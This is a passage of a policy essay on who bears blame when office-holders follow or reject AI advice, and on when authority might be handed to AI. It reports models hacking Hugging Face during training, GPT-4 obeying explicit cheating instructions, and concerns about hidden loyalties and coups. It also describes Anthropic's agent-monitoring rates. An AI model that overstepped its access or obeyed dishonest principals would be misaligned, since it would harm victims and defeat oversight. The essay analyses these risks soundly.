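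Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table gives the average ratings, where higher numbers mean less risk of liability.

| What the doctor did | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Followed advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 |
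| Rejected the unusual dose and gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Rejected the standard dose and gave the unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose looks worst because she departed from both the AI and normal practice. In 2020, participants rated the doctor 1.22 points higher on average when she gave the dose the AI recommended, whichever dose that was. They rated her 0.68 points higher on average when she gave the standard dose, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Following the AI therefore protected her more than following normal practice did.

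By 2023 these effects had fallen to 0.42 and 0.29 points. Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a successful replication, and the four ratings do come in the same order, but the protection from following the AI was about a third as large as in the original study. The participants came from different online panels, so the drop does not prove that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

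The 2023 study also included 248 doctors at four German university hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than American laypeople overall, but their penalty for a colleague who rejected standard advice was 0.72 points, almost exactly the same as the Americans'. This matters for judges and military officers because members of their own profession usually review their conduct.

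### Radiologists in front of mock juries

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI. The share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

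The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but jurors treated it as more serious when the AI had caught the bleed. The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, thinks many people imagine AI is always right. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

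Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a follow-up from March 2026, varied the order of work. Its 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning. Nearly 75 percent found that she had failed in her duty if she looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent if she had also read it beforehand. A judge who decides before seeing the AI's advice works in the same order, which may protect the judge from blame as well as from undue influence. AJMC (2026), a health-care journal, cautions that nobody yet knows whether a double reading helps when the AI misses the problem. Jurors might also give credit for a first reading that lasted five seconds, just as the public gives credit to a judge who barely looks at the file.

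### What carries over from medicine

The experiments are probably relevant to blame outside hospitals. Voters, journalists and superior officers are also laypeople when it comes to AI, and they too will learn after the harm that a machine had been right. Reviewers who know the outcome tend to think the warning should have been obvious, whether it concerned a brain scan or a building full of civilians.

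The sums of money do not apply to executives or commanders, because these jurors were deciding whether a doctor should pay. Patients can sue doctors for ordinary carelessness, while the business judgment rule protects most directors and an honest mistake is usually a defence for a commander. Medicine also has standard doses, but most plant closures have no standard decision, so an executive who rejects an AI's advice cannot be faulted for departing from normal practice or defend herself by saying she followed it.

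A missed bleed in a patient eventually shows up, but a judge's mistakes in bail decisions usually show up only when she releases someone. Fear of blame should therefore make her follow advice to jail much more closely than advice to release.

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city, however, released 54 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended jailing. They deferred to the algorithm mainly before competitive elections. The incentive is real, but it does not seem to overwhelm judges whose jobs are secure.

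### How penalties produce deference

Suppose an office-holder cares only about avoiding punishment and believes the AI's advice has a probability *q* of being wrong. Let *F* be the penalty for following wrong advice and *R* the penalty for rejecting correct advice. Her expected penalty is *qF* if she follows the advice and (1 − *q*)*R* if she rejects it. Rejecting is safer for her only if *q* > *R*/(*F* + *R*).

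The table applies this to someone who is 70 percent sure the advice is wrong. The penalties are in arbitrary points and could stand for lost promotions, bad publicity or damages.

| How the institution punishes | *F* | *R* | Expected penalty for following | Expected penalty for rejecting | How sure she must be to reject safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 50% |
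| In the ratio of the brain-bleed verdicts | 10 | 15 | 7 | 4.5 | 60% |
| Wrong rejections three times as hard | 10 | 30 | 7 | 9 | 75% |
| As above, with the AI's advice accepted as an excuse | 2 | 30 | 1.4 | 9 | 94% |

In the last two rows, she protects herself by approving advice she thinks is probably wrong. Her institution set up the penalties to make her careful, but they lead her to approve whatever the AI advises.

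This problem gets worse as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI errs in 6 percent of cases, an override is just worth making when the evidence against its advice is about 16 times as common among its mistakes as among its correct recommendations. To be 75 percent sure the AI is wrong, she needs evidence about 47 times as common, and to be 94 percent sure, about 235 times. Hardly any evidence in an ordinary file is that strong.

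Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies of radiologists, describes the risk to doctors: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". Penn State quotes him as adding that when doctors defer to AI for this reason, patients face unnecessary tests and anxiety. Similar deference by judges would lead to unnecessary jail time for defendants.

The ratio measured in the brain-bleed case is fairly mild and would change the behaviour only of someone 50 to 60 percent sure. The danger is greater where an institution treats agreement with the AI as a complete defence. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an argument that doctors may eventually be negligent if they ignore highly accurate tools. If courts accept that argument without also punishing blind agreement, they will move medicine towards the bottom of the table.

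Giving reviewers the AI's error rates helps less than it first appears. In the brain-bleed case, the error rate made jurors more forgiving of a radiologist who had agreed with a mistaken AI, which lowers *F*. If *R* had stayed the same, a radiologist would have needed to be about 69 percent sure that the AI was wrong before rejecting its advice, up from 60. Brown University says that error rates also make jurors more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the AI, but gives no figure, so the net effect is unclear.

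A better remedy is to punish carelessness instead of bad outcomes. A reviewer would ask what the judge knew, what she checked and why she agreed or disagreed with the system, whether the mistake was an approval or an override. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, endorses a similar rule for doctors. They should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the system produced it, and should record that reason at the time. Under such a rule, a judge who released a defendant and recorded that his sister had offered to drive him to court would have a defence if he failed to appear, but a judge who recorded only that the risk score was low would not.

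### Delegating the dirty work

Penalties matter for a different reason when the office-holder wants the wrong thing done. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people ask for more cheating when they can get it from a machine without spelling it out. According to a summary of the same title by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, one of the institutions involved, the research covered 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

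In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more if they reported a higher number. When they reported it themselves, 95 percent were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them:

- If they wrote the rules for what it should report, about 75 percent stayed honest.
- If they chose which earlier player's data to train it on, about half did.
- If they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 12 to 16 percent did.

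The dial let people profit from a lie without telling one, or even asking for one.

The researchers also compared machines with human agents who stood to gain money by obeying. When the instructions explicitly asked for cheating on the die rolls, 42 percent of the people complied, while GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time. In a tax game the figures were 26 and 61 percent. Replacing a subordinate with software therefore removes a safeguard against a dishonest principal, much as replacing soldiers with machines would remove one against a government that wants to commit a massacre. The models are now old, and later ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was to forbid cheating explicitly in the instructions for that task, which is little use when the principal writes the instructions and wants the cheating.

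The sums were small, nobody was hurt, and no one had to explain their behaviour afterwards. The evidence that people behave worse with an AI than with a human agent was also weaker than the evidence that vague instructions invite dishonesty. But an executive is often in much the same position as the participants with the dial, telling a pricing system to maximise profit without asking how. According to the summary, a rental platform's AI tool, marketed as maximising profit, ended up in allegedly unlawful price-fixing.

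An inquiry that questions only the person who approved the output would miss the person who set the system's goal. It should also obtain the instructions and ask whoever set the goal how they expected the system to reach it. It should ask the same of an official who set a bail threshold or a general who set a casualty ceiling. They will find the question harder to evade if the institution has to keep the instructions and the names of those who wrote them.

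### Why nobody can sue the judge

A wrongly jailed person can rarely sue the judge responsible. American judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they plainly had no jurisdiction. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a woman could not sue an Indiana judge who had approved her mother's request to sterilise her when she was 15. He had held no hearing, and she had believed that she was having her appendix removed. Other countries also protect judges. In Germany, a judge is liable for a breach of duty in a judgment only if the breach is a crime.

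Judges' immunity from damages is meant to let them rule without fearing a lawsuit from every losing party. They are instead held accountable through appeals, published reasons and, for serious misconduct, discipline or removal. Prosecutors can still charge a judge who takes a bribe.

One advantage of judicial immunity is that a judge faces no damages whether she follows an AI's advice or rejects it, so she has less reason than a doctor to defer to it. Contested elections restore some of the pressure to defer, which is an argument against letting voters remove judges over a single case.

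The substitutes for a lawsuit are weakest in routine cases, where courts have the most to gain from AI. A man wrongly jailed for three weeks may be free before an appeal court hears his case. Judges seldom publish detailed reasons for a five-minute bail decision, and no authority removes a judge for an honest mistake. A court system that relies on appeals to correct AI-assisted rulings therefore has to tell defendants that an AI advised the judge, give them the AI's output and hear their appeals within days.

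### Who should pay

Victims need compensation whether or not anyone deserves blame. The main candidates for paying it differ in what they can control.

| Who pays | What it can control | Effect on later decisions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-holder | How carefully she checks | More care, or more deference | She may have had no way to see the error, or too little money to pay for it |
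| Institution | Caseloads, testing and choice of system | A reason to test and to allow enough time | Taxpayers or shareholders bear the cost |
| Supplier | Design, training data and updates | A reason to correct the fault for every customer | The victim must usually show that the software caused the harm |
| Compensation fund | Nothing directly | Little, unless contributions rise with errors | Nobody has to explain what happened |

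Holding the office-holder personally liable is usually the worst choice for honest errors, because it penalises someone who had little control over the failure and gives her a reason to defer to the AI. Many radiologists seem to expect this outcome, though not all want it. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 percent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm caused by an AI's result, while 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Personal liability makes more sense for lies, bribes and wilful blindness.

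The institution should pay first, because it decides how many cases a judge hears and whether anyone tests the AI's score. In most legal systems, companies and hospitals already pay for their employees' carelessness, but the state often does not. Lima and colleagues noted in 2021 that at least 21 American states paid nothing to wrongly convicted people, however long they had spent in prison. A legislature that introduces AI advice into bail hearings could at least create a right to payment for anyone jailed because of a false record or a software fault.

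Suppliers can correct a fault everywhere at once, but claims against them often fail. A New Jersey court released a man who was then accused of murder, and the victim's mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, the risk score that judges later tested in Wisconsin. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeal court upheld the dismissal of her claim because the score was not a "product" under the state's product liability law. A new European directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it may not help a defendant who spends three weeks in jail and loses a job but leaves in good health.

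*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that it is hard to prove a system caused an error when nobody can see how it reached its result. A court could reduce this problem by presuming that the software was at fault whenever the supplier refuses to disclose the inputs or cannot rerun the case.

Military suppliers have an extra defence in the United States. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. The last condition is useful for AI because it gives a supplier a reason to tell the army about a flaw. But foreign civilians injured by a faulty targeting system would still find it very hard to sue anyone, so a compensation fund may be their only realistic source of money.

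A compensation fund can pay victims quickly because they don't have to prove fault. The United States has financed one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s with a small tax on each dose. A court's fund could charge the supplier for every recommendation. If a system handled 10,000 cases a year and contributed to ten proven wrongful jailings, each worth $20,000, the charge would be $20 a case. A supplier whose system contributed to only five would pay $10 a case, so suppliers would have a reason to improve their systems. Many victims would get nothing from the fund, however, because wrongful jailings are so hard to prove.

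These rules can work together. In the case of the man jailed because a clerk mistakenly recorded that he had missed a hearing, the state would pay him at once. It could then recover part of the money from the supplier if the contract required the software to show judges that record and the software did not. The official in charge of the system would have to explain to an outside body why nobody had tested it for false entries. The judge would have to explain what she had checked, and would face discipline only if she had the entry in front of her and time to question it.

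A court has to assign most of the responsibility for wrong decisions in its contracts and job descriptions before it switches the AI system on. If it waits until a man has lost his job because of a wrong decision, the supplier will cite the clause under which its software only advises, and the court will blame the judge.

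## Deciding whether to hand over authority as AI improves

Rules about who is accountable for an AI-assisted ruling assume that a human judge will still make the ruling. Forecasters disagree about whether people will still serve as judges, executives and military commanders as AI improves, and whether those who do will have any real influence over decisions.

### Forecasts that people will stay in charge

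Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect people to stay in control of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to monitoring machines.

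This forecast supports today's rules less than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor think that having a person approve every AI decision removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving decisions without really reviewing them or the system loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, automatic shut-offs, and monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly. With these safeguards, people would keep control of the system but give up final authority over most individual cases.

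As evidence that change is slow, they cite their own review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, including criminal risk scores. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. But the review may be a poor guide to how quickly language models are adopted, because a judge can start using one without waiting for her court to buy anything.

In slides from 2023, the economists Korinek and Juelfs list seven objections to the idea that human labour will become redundant. One is that people will keep "nostalgic" jobs, in which customers want a human, though Korinek and Juelfs do not predict that these jobs will survive. Their paper, *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, finds that a planner who wanted to maximise total welfare would phase out work as its value fell, starting with the people who produced least and enjoyed their jobs least. Judges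 and chief executives would presumably be among the last to stop working.

The economist Daniel Susskind separates wanting a person to do a task from believing that a person ought to do it. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, he points out that chess is more popular than ever, although computers beat every human player, because audiences want to watch people. Defendants aren't in court to watch the judge, so his example of a dying patient who wants someone to feel her suffering as well as understand it may be a closer comparison. Some litigants may want that too. But Susskind doubts that people would still prefer a human judge no matter how good AI became, and the human-AI fairness gap may also shrink as AI improves.

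Susskind argues that only moral reasons that do not depend on results can hold however much AI improves. Sparrow's claim that someone must answer for a killing is roughly such a reason. The claim that human judges explain their rulings better does depend on results, because a machine may one day explain rulings better than they do.

Susskind also makes a purely economic case for human work. Even if machines did everything better, leaving people idle would be wasteful, so people would do the tasks in which machines' relative advantage was smallest. This is little reassurance to office-holders, because it implies that people would have some work, possibly at a very low wage, but not that they would have the final say over anything.

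### How competition could empty the office

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do that work, the organisations that delegate most to it will displace the others. Politicians might still pass laws but depend on AI to tell them what to pass, how to draft it and what existing law means.

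Suppose one retailer lets software set prices and order stock, while another has managers approve each change. The first reacts within minutes and pays fewer managers, so it can undercut the second, which loses customers and then investors. To catch up, the second gives each manager more changes to approve, until nobody reads them. It also stops training new managers because it expects software to replace them, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". After a few years, the company may have nobody left who could take the decisions back from the software.

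Military commanders face pressure to automate from enemies who approve attacks faster. A general who insists on taking ten minutes to approve each target has to explain any battle he loses to an opponent who takes ten seconds. Rulers also have a domestic reason to automate because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, AI systems that their owners can control do not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction.

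Criminal courts face almost no competition of this kind. A defendant cannot take his case to a faster court in the next county, a court with a backlog does not go bankrupt, and faster judges do not give a country a military advantage. Commercial courts are an exception, since companies can name a private arbitrator or a foreign court in their contracts. If AI makes those alternatives much cheaper, public courts may lose business disputes while keeping criminal and family cases.

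Judges could still lose real authority even though courts have no competitors. Lawyers who use AI can file more claims and longer briefs, and judges may then need AI to read them. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI-drafted laws could become too complex for people to understand unaided, in which case a judge would depend on AI to tell her what the law is. But a legislature can relieve this pressure by hiring more judges. Unlike a retailer that hires more managers, it has no competitor that could put it out of business.

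*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, delegation might stop at the tasks AI already does well. However, people can keep formal authority but lose real control even without much further progress. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds reviewing each name were using a system from 2023.

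### Laws, customers and treaties

A law that limits delegation to AI for every competitor removes the advantage of delegating more than the others. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators, which neglected safety until regulators made them bear the cost. They also think safety helps explain why Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving car companies, did best. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind.

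Kulveit and colleagues reply that the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it or lobby against it. Evasion would be easy if the rule only required human approval, because an inspector can't see whether a manager thought before approving a decision. A regulator could enforce the rule better if it also required companies to test their managers with planted errors and report how many the managers caught.

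Governments must also want to regulate. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged slower AI development, but President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

Customers may discourage companies from delegating decisions to AI if they are willing to pay for a person who answers for mistakes. A hospital buying drugs can demand the right to question a named manager and inspect the supplier's records. Narayanan and Kapoor add that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense. But they admit that consumers find it hard to judge how safe a product is, so someone buying a toaster is unlikely to pay extra for human control she cannot see.

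Treaties could limit races between states if each side could verify the other's compliance. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Human control of weapons would be harder to verify than a ban on a type of weapon. Inspectors can count missiles, but an army can remove the approval step from a targeting system by changing its software, without changing how the weapon looks. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their confidence in regulation does not extend to it.

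### How fast delegation moved in 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which measured how much of its own AI research its Claude models do. Its scale runs from 0, where AI has no part in the work, to 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Claude did at least large chunks of the task in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work reached level 5.

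Anthropic reported these figures about itself, using internal records such as Slack messages (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). It acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). The index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how much faster or better the work gets. In the same month, Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

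About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the billion or so that Anthropic analysed for August. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, which Business Today puts at one or two in every 1,000, and passed about 50 to human reviewers. By these figures, the reviewers received about one transcript in every one to two million.

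Besides the 50 transcripts, Anthropic's staff see the results of the agents they direct, which gives them another way to supervise. But nobody can read most of what the agents do. This arrangement is close to the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it works only if the monitors pick the right 50 transcripts. The Next Web reports that reviewing code by hand has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. That gives managers a reason to review less of it.

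People who control an AI may step in too late, as an incident at OpenAI shows. According to Ghaffary, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it had paused some training of its models after finding that they had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An AI laboratory probably delegates faster than almost any other institution, because its staff understand the tools, it can usually correct faulty code easily, and it has aggressive competitors. The jump from 1 to 26 percent is therefore a poor forecast for courts. But it shows that an organisation under pressure can change how it works within six months, so a legislature that reviews its rules every ten years could miss the whole change.

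### Many office-holders as a check on power

Keeping humans in these offices may also make it harder for a few people to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that overthrowing a government has so far required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. AI that can replace those people removes that requirement. The researchers fear that leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves, that someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that other people trust, and that a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself.

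The more people an unlawful plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to take part. Suppose a single refusal makes the plan fail, and each person independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. Everyone would comply about 36 percent of the time if the plan needed 20 people, but only about once in 28,500 attempts if it needed 200.

Courts provide the same kind of protection. A government that wants to jail its critics has to pressure or replace many judges, and some of them will tell the public. If one model decides every case, the government only needs to change the model's instructions. Executives are a weaker check, but a government still needs companies to agree to shut down its opponents' bank accounts or phone lines.

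Critics can reply, as Heller does about weapons, that developers could build a rule against unlawful orders into the AI. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the rule holds when someone tries to get around it. An unlawful plan that relies on the model then has a 5 percent chance of success, which is much better protection than 20 people provide. By the same arithmetic, matching it would take 59 independent people.

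The comparison assumes that people refuse independently and that the rule in the AI stays in place, and both assumptions are doubtful. People do not refuse independently, because leaders choose loyal subordinates and fear spreads. The rule may not stay in place, because whoever controls the training can remove it, and a secret loyalty could leave it looking intact. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend building such rules into AI and auditing it for hidden loyalties. An army could use both the rule and people who can refuse, so that anyone with an unlawful plan would have to defeat the rule and win over the people.

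This argument does not support keeping one person at the top, because human generals and presidents are the people who stage coups. Officials who approve everything put before them also offer little protection, since they would approve an unlawful order too.

Keeping judges and officers human also would not prevent attacks that don't need their cooperation. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post about one of Anthropic's models, argues that as strong hacking abilities spread, a smaller group could disrupt a country's politics by attacking its digital infrastructure. Human officials would still make it harder for the attackers to govern afterwards.

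### A procedure for transferring a decision

The Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from 2017, say that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene interprets this as allowing machines to make decisions as long as people have deliberately decided that they should. John Havens, who led an engineering body's work on AI ethics, told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement was a system that works 99 percent of the time with a person told to sit and watch.

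Taken together, these remarks suggest that an institution should openly transfer one class of decisions at a time instead of letting human review weaken everywhere. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write down why a person holds the office and what evidence would change that. If the reason is accuracy, a test can settle the matter. If the reason is that a person should answer for a killing, no test can, and the institution should say so.
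2. Run the AI on live cases alongside the people who decide them, without showing them its answers.
3. Start with frequent decisions whose results soon become known and whose mistakes are cheap to correct.
4. Ask for consent from the people who would bear the mistakes.
5. Give them an appeal to a person who has the time to decide the case afresh.
6. Make the transfer expire after a few years unless the institution renews it, name an error rate that would end it sooner, and keep enough trained people to take the work back.

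Testing on live cases matters because results from old records can be misleading. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting that a doctor had already spotted the problem. A bail model could have a similar flaw if its training data included notes that officials added after the hearing.

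The worse a mistake would be, the more evidence an institution should have before it hands over authority. To be 95 percent confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious error. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, a court that hears 2,000 cases a year will hear only 1,000 before each replacement and never finish the test. The contract should therefore let the court keep the version it tested, even after better ones appear.

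Schneier suggests in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* that once people have settled the rules, machines could apply them and return hard cases to humans. This division of work could help an institution choose which decisions to transfer first, if it checks that the machine can identify hard cases.

### Money claims, prices and strikes

The table applies the main tests to three decisions.

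| Test | Small money claim | Price change | Strike on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders measure the errors? | Partly | Mostly | Rarely |
| Can those at risk consent? | Yes | Usually, by choosing where to shop | No |
| Can they appeal in time? | Yes | Yes, for a refund | No |
| Can anyone undo a mistake? | Yes, by returning the money | Yes | No |

A court could begin with refund claims under $500 that it decides from documents. Because judges sometimes disagree, it should first have two judges decide the same files separately. If they reach the same result in 85 percent of cases, an AI that agrees with each of them about as often is behaving roughly like a third judge. Other judges should then examine the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI.

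Both parties should consent to a ruling by the AI after the dispute begins, because a retailer could otherwise hide the consent in its terms of sale. If retailers refuse in order to cause delay, the legislature could let the customer choose the AI and give the retailer a free appeal instead of a veto. The experiment should end if judges who recheck a random sample of the AI's rulings disagree with it clearly more often than they disagree with one another.

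The case for handing over authority is strongest for price changes, and many companies have already done so. If software proposes 5,000 price changes a day and a manager spends 30 seconds on each, checking each day's changes takes about 42 hours. The company could let the software set prices in a randomly chosen half of its shops for six months, then compare profits and complaints between the two halves and have a lawyer check how the software reached its prices.

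An executive should still choose the goal and the limits, because an instruction to maximise profit can lead software into price-fixing. After automated trading apparently contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced rules that halt trading when prices move too far. A company could similarly stop its pricing software if average prices rise by more than 10 percent in a day. Customers cannot really consent to the price of a medicine they need to stay alive, so a person should approve any large increase in that price.

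The decision to strike a person fails nearly every test for handing authority to AI. An army is also unlikely to let outsiders examine 3,000 strikes, and even if it did, the results would go out of date as the enemy changed its behaviour. A defence ministry should therefore keep requiring an officer to approve attacks on people.

The ministry could let software cancel attacks long before it lets software approve them. It would need much weaker evidence to do so, because the software could only prevent a killing that a person had already approved. Suppose software watches a building after an officer has approved a strike, and cancels the strike if children walk in. If the software is wrong, a fighter escapes, and the army may find him again. The enemy might learn to trigger false cancellations, so the ministry would need to let an officer restore the strike after looking at the images himself.
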